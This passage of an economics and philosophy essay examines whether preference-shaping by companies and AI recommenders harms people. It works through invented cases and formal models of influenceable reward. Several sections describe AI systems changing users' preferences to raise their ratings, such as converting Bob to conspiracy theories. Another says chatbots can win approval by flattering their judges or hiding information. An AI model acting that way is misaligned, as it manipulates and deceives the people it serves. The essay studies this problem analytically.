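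Jonathan's case is just like Vera's under the AJBT standard. Each had a clear preference, somebody changed it, and each is now happy with the change. Yet most people would welcome the warnings and feel uneasy about the noodles. The standard leaves out the fact that the warnings drew Jonathan's attention to a real danger, which he could check for himself, while the recommender gave Vera no new reason to prefer noodles and worked for the company's profit.

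If a choice architect relies on later approval, the standard can rule out only influence that fails to win that approval. The promotion would have violated the standard if Vera had disliked the noodles, but the company already had a reason to avoid that, because unhappy customers cancel.

Relying on earlier approval would stop the noodle promotion, but also the warnings to Jonathan and much education. A choice architect could require approval both before and after the nudge, as Ted the smoker and Joan the student gave. This would protect Vera, but Jonathan would keep using his phone.

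Sunstein would settle such cases by asking directly about welfare. That works for Jonathan, since a crash is bad for him whatever he thinks of phones. For Vera, somebody would have to decide whether a 10 from her new taste is worth more than a 9 from her old one. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create. He proposes judging these systems by whether they add to people's lasting capabilities to flourish. Like Hausman's rules, this avoids choosing between Vera's tastes, but somebody else has to decide what flourishing means for her.

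### Hidden prices and spreading tastes

Sugden can object to some of the tricks a company might use on Vera. Suppose the noodle plan costs $60 a week for the first month and $90 after that, and the company mentions the increase only in the small print. Vera wrongly thinks her options include a year of noodles at $60 a week. As with insurance contracts, Sugden can recommend a rule that makes the company display the later price.

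In the original story, Vera has no false belief for a label to correct. Sugden also wouldn't say that she lacks autonomy, because he takes autonomy to be a person's sense of being in control of her actions, whether or not she approves of her preferences on reflection. When people complain that psychological mechanisms govern our choices, he asks what else could govern them. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a perfect reasoner can be autonomous, but it is weaker in Vera's case, because a company is using her psychology to sell her noodles.

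Dold and Rizzo's idea of agency doesn't help Vera either, because it too is a person's own sense of control. In a note to *The limits of opportunity-only*, they say that this sidesteps the problem of the "happy slave", whose preferences come from oppression or manipulation but who still feels in charge. They accept this because they regard welfare as subjective. Vera feels entirely in control when she orders noodles, so they would find no loss of agency.

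Dold and Rizzo imagine a hypermarket opening in a small German town. In his reply, Sugden describes how it might affect people who never go there. It could change its customers' tastes, which could then spread through the town and leave other residents feeling less in control of their lives.

Suppose Otto still buys his bread from the old grocer at the old price. His friends now serve food from the hypermarket, and after a year of their dinners he finds the grocer's bread dull and wishes the hypermarket had never come. Yet he has one more shop to choose from than before. If the grocer had closed or raised prices, Otto would have lost an option, and Sugden's theory could describe the loss. Otto also couldn't have refused the change in his taste, because he never dealt with the hypermarket. Sugden concedes that he doesn't consider this possibility in his book.

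The concession matters because Sugden defends markets to each citizen by pointing to what that citizen can choose. It doesn't imply that economists should count every spreading taste as a harm. If Otto's friends joined a choir, he might come to find quiet evenings dull, but few people would want to regulate choirs for that reason. Sugden's theory, however, gives no way to distinguish the hypermarket case from the choir case.

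His theorem about markets has the same limitation. The proof doesn't depend on where preferences come from, so competitive markets would satisfy SIOC even if firms had shaped every taste in the economy. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) restates the older first welfare theorem for economies in which AI systems can shape preferences and have unpriced effects on people. Competitive markets are then efficient only under further conditions, including that prices reflect those effects. Nobody charges the hypermarket for its effect on Otto's taste in bread, so that condition would fail in his town. Sugden's theorem still holds there, because it guarantees Otto only that certain trades are open to him.

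### Which preferences should a machine serve?

An AI system that learns from people's reactions may change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. At step *t* the world is in state *sₜ* and the person is in a cognitive state *θₜ*, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she rates what the system does. The system takes an action *aₜ*, and the probabilities

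*T*(*sₜ₊₁*, *θₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*, *θₜ*, *aₜ*)

describe what happens next both to the world and to her. Her rating of the step is *R_θ*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*), which depends on *θ*. The designer therefore has to decide which *θ* should do the rating.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. The system will therefore convert him, although he didn't want this at the start.

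The same thing can happen to Vera even if the company makes no special effort to sell noodles. Suppose she rates noodles at 4 for the first five weeks of eating them, and then her taste changes and she rates them at 10 from then on. Over *H* weeks the noodles would score 5 × 4 + 10(*H* − 5) = 10*H* − 30, while vegetables would score 9*H*. The noodles score higher if *H* is more than 30. A system that maximizes her ratings over a year will change her taste, because noodles score 490 over that period and vegetables score 468. A system that maximizes them over only 26 weeks will leave her with vegetables, which score 234 to the noodles' 230.

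A shorter horizon isn't always safer. Clickbait gets a high rating at once but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for immediate ratings will use it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and find a fault in each.

| Preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
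|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It pays to change her early and collect high ratings later |
| Those she has at the end | Any influence succeeds if she ends up approving |
| Those she had at the start | The system holds her to tastes she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Those she has at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often the system may do nothing |
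| Those she has now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change her |
| All those she could come to have | Often doing nothing is the only action that none of them rejects |

Helping a person satisfy a preference can also make them lose it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he will hate it. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. If it kept serving his original ambition after that, it would keep him writing however miserable he became. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly objects that a system tied closely to a user's historical preferences will fit less and less well as society changes.

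Developers often use later approval to train chatbots, by asking people to compare finished answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to serving the preferences people have at the end. A chatbot can win approval by flattering the people who judge it or by hiding information from them.

The last and most cautious rule in the table allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every preference they could come to have. The company could deliver Vera's food fresher, since she would want that whatever her taste, but it couldn't promote noodles, because with her earlier taste she would rate that below doing nothing. Like Bernheim and Rangel's method, the rule gives little guidance when tastes conflict. Doing nothing is also hard to define here, because the app has to list the four plans in some order, just as the cafeteria director has to put the food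 somewhere.

The examples are small and invented, so they show that each rule can fail, not how often it would. But Carroll and colleagues assumed that the designer knew all of a person's possible preferences and how they would change. A real designer would know much less and would still have to choose among the same rules. Carroll and colleagues also point out that Bob's story could be retold, with every number the same, so that the influence seemed good for him. So the ratings in such a model aren't enough to tell whether a person resembles Jonathan or Vera.

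### A seller who leaves tastes alone

Companies can also profit from people without changing their tastes. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, study customers who sign a contract with good intentions and later give in to temptation, which sophisticated customers expect and naive ones don't. Becoming sophisticated takes effort, and people make that effort only if staying naive would leave them worse off.

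One of their examples could describe a gym. A full membership is worth 1 to a customer who uses it fully, and the gym charges 1 for it. Naive customers expect to use it fully but use only half, so they lose 0.5. Suppose the effort of becoming sophisticated is as bad for a customer as losing some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Then a loss of *x* leaves a share 1 − *x* of customers naive. The gym earns *x* more from each naive customer than from a sophisticated one, so it chooses *x* to maximize (1 − *x*) × *x*, which gives *x* = 0.5. With a larger loss, the gym would earn more from each naive customer, but too few customers would stay naive.

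Suppose reminders get some members to use the gym as they had planned. Reaching more people with reminders would always help customers overall if the number of naive customers were fixed, but it may not when customers can respond to exploitation.

| Share of customers whom reminders help | Value of the membership if fully used, and its price | What naive customers use | Their loss |
|---|---|---|---|
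| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just under 37% | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Just over 37% | 0.5 | Nothing | 0.5 |

Heavy use is expensive for the gym. As more members turn up, it sells a slightly smaller membership at a lower price, and naive customers lose less. Once about 37 percent turn up, the gym profits more from a much smaller membership that suits the members who respond to reminders, while the remaining naive customers pay for it and never go. The gym's extra profit from each naive customer has shrunk by then, so it is less concerned about driving them to become sophisticated.

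The average customer's loss, including the effort of becoming sophisticated, jumps from about 0.18 to 0.24 at that point. Without reminders it was about 0.38, so customers in this example are still better off with them. Balzer and Young chose the numbers to show that the reversal can happen, and they give a condition under which more effective nudges always help. Still, the example shows that choice architects can go wrong by assuming that sellers won't respond.

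Balzer and Young also qualify Sugden's claim that competition protects people with inconsistent preferences. Fruit sellers compete away the profit from Cleo's circular preferences because she can see the price of each swap. But gyms compete to offer what naive customers *think* they will use, and a gym that exploited them less would look like a worse deal. Competing firms can therefore exploit people more than a monopoly would, and competition sometimes leaves consumers worse off overall.

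Unlike Vera, these customers can complain about what happened to them. Many people would admit they overestimate how often they will go to the gym, so Sugden could recommend a rule about gym contracts the same way he does for small print.

### Judging how the taste came about

If Vera had come to love noodles on a holiday in Japan, her tastes, options and satisfaction could all be the same as they are now, and only the way she acquired the taste would differ. Several proposed revisions to the standards therefore take into account how people's preferences form.

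Amartya Sen distinguishes two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect concerns what people can achieve, and the process aspect concerns whether they choose for themselves and whether others interfere. Sen also thinks freedom includes being able to question one's own preferences and the norms behind them. On this view, economists should ask both which plans Vera can buy and how she acquired her taste.

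Economists could apply this repair without a standard of undistorted preference by restricting what companies may do, for example by making the app tell Vera that it promotes noodles because they are profitable. Enforcing such a rule doesn't require knowing what she really wants. But if economists ask whether her taste would survive proper reflection, they have to say what proper reflection would conclude, and Sugden's objection to the inner rational agent applies again. Vera might favour vegetables if she reflects after a medical check-up but noodles if she reflects over dinner.

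A related fix is to protect people's ability to revise what they want. Dold and Schubert (2018) propose thinking of the self as a capacity to keep learning and reflecting on new preferences, rather than dividing it into rational and irrational parts. The company could let Vera switch off its recommendations, look at her old ratings or cancel with one tap. These measures add to her opportunities, so Sugden has no reason to oppose them, and they don't favour either of her tastes. But Vera is happy with noodles, so she may never use these options.

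In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) gives the assistant a more active part. He fears that large-scale nudging by AI could turn soft paternalism into "soft totalitarianism", and wants assistants to ask open-ended questions, as Socrates did, and leave the conclusions to the user. Such questions would give Vera a chance to reconsider. But the assistant has to choose what to ask, and asking about her health would probably steer her towards vegetables. His approach doesn't require knowing her true preference as long as the assistant has no answer in mind, but it would be hard to check whether it has one.

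A more direct fix is to limit how much a system may influence people. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, and that designers should limit that influence. One of their proposals restricts how far a system may shift people's preferences from what they would have been under some baseline policy.

The company could apply such a limit by showing a random group of customers the four plans in a random order, with no recommendations. Suppose 10 percent of that group choose noodles after a year, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. The recommender has then raised the share by 50 percentage points, and a regulator could cap the increase at, say, 10 points. This doesn't require anyone to know what any customer truly wants. The customers in the comparison group have seen advertisements and eaten with friends, so their tastes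 are distorted too, but comparing the two groups shows how much difference this recommender made. If tastes spread as they did in Otto's town, the comparison would understate the effect, because noodle lovers would also have influenced the comparison group.

However, a cap treats all influence alike, so it would restrict the warnings that changed Jonathan's mind and a language course that left its students loving Italian films. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements, separates "legitimate" changes of preference from others and argues that developers need to understand what caused a change before they decide whether to follow it. A regulator would have to make a similar distinction to exempt the warnings from the cap. She could base it on honesty or on who profits without taking a view about Jonathan's true preferences, but she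 would need such a view to base it on whether his new preference was better.

Kanwal and Tran also propose two tests. People should endorse what happened to them, judged by their preferences at the end, and their short-term wants, goals and values shouldn't conflict too much. Vera would pass both. She endorses the noodles, and her preferences would conflict even less if the company also persuaded her that eating noodles was part of who she is. These tests therefore have the same weakness as later approval, and the cap protects her better.

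Someone still has to decide where to set the cap and whom to exempt. Using his method, Sugden could ask citizens whether they want companies to be free to reshape their tastes for profit. Many would probably say no because they know they are open to influence, which is also why they would accept a rule about small print. But he would have to ask Vera before the promotion, since afterwards she would see nothing wrong with it. A rule based on her earlier answer would bind the person she has become, whereas Sugden's continuing person accepts her later preferences as her own.
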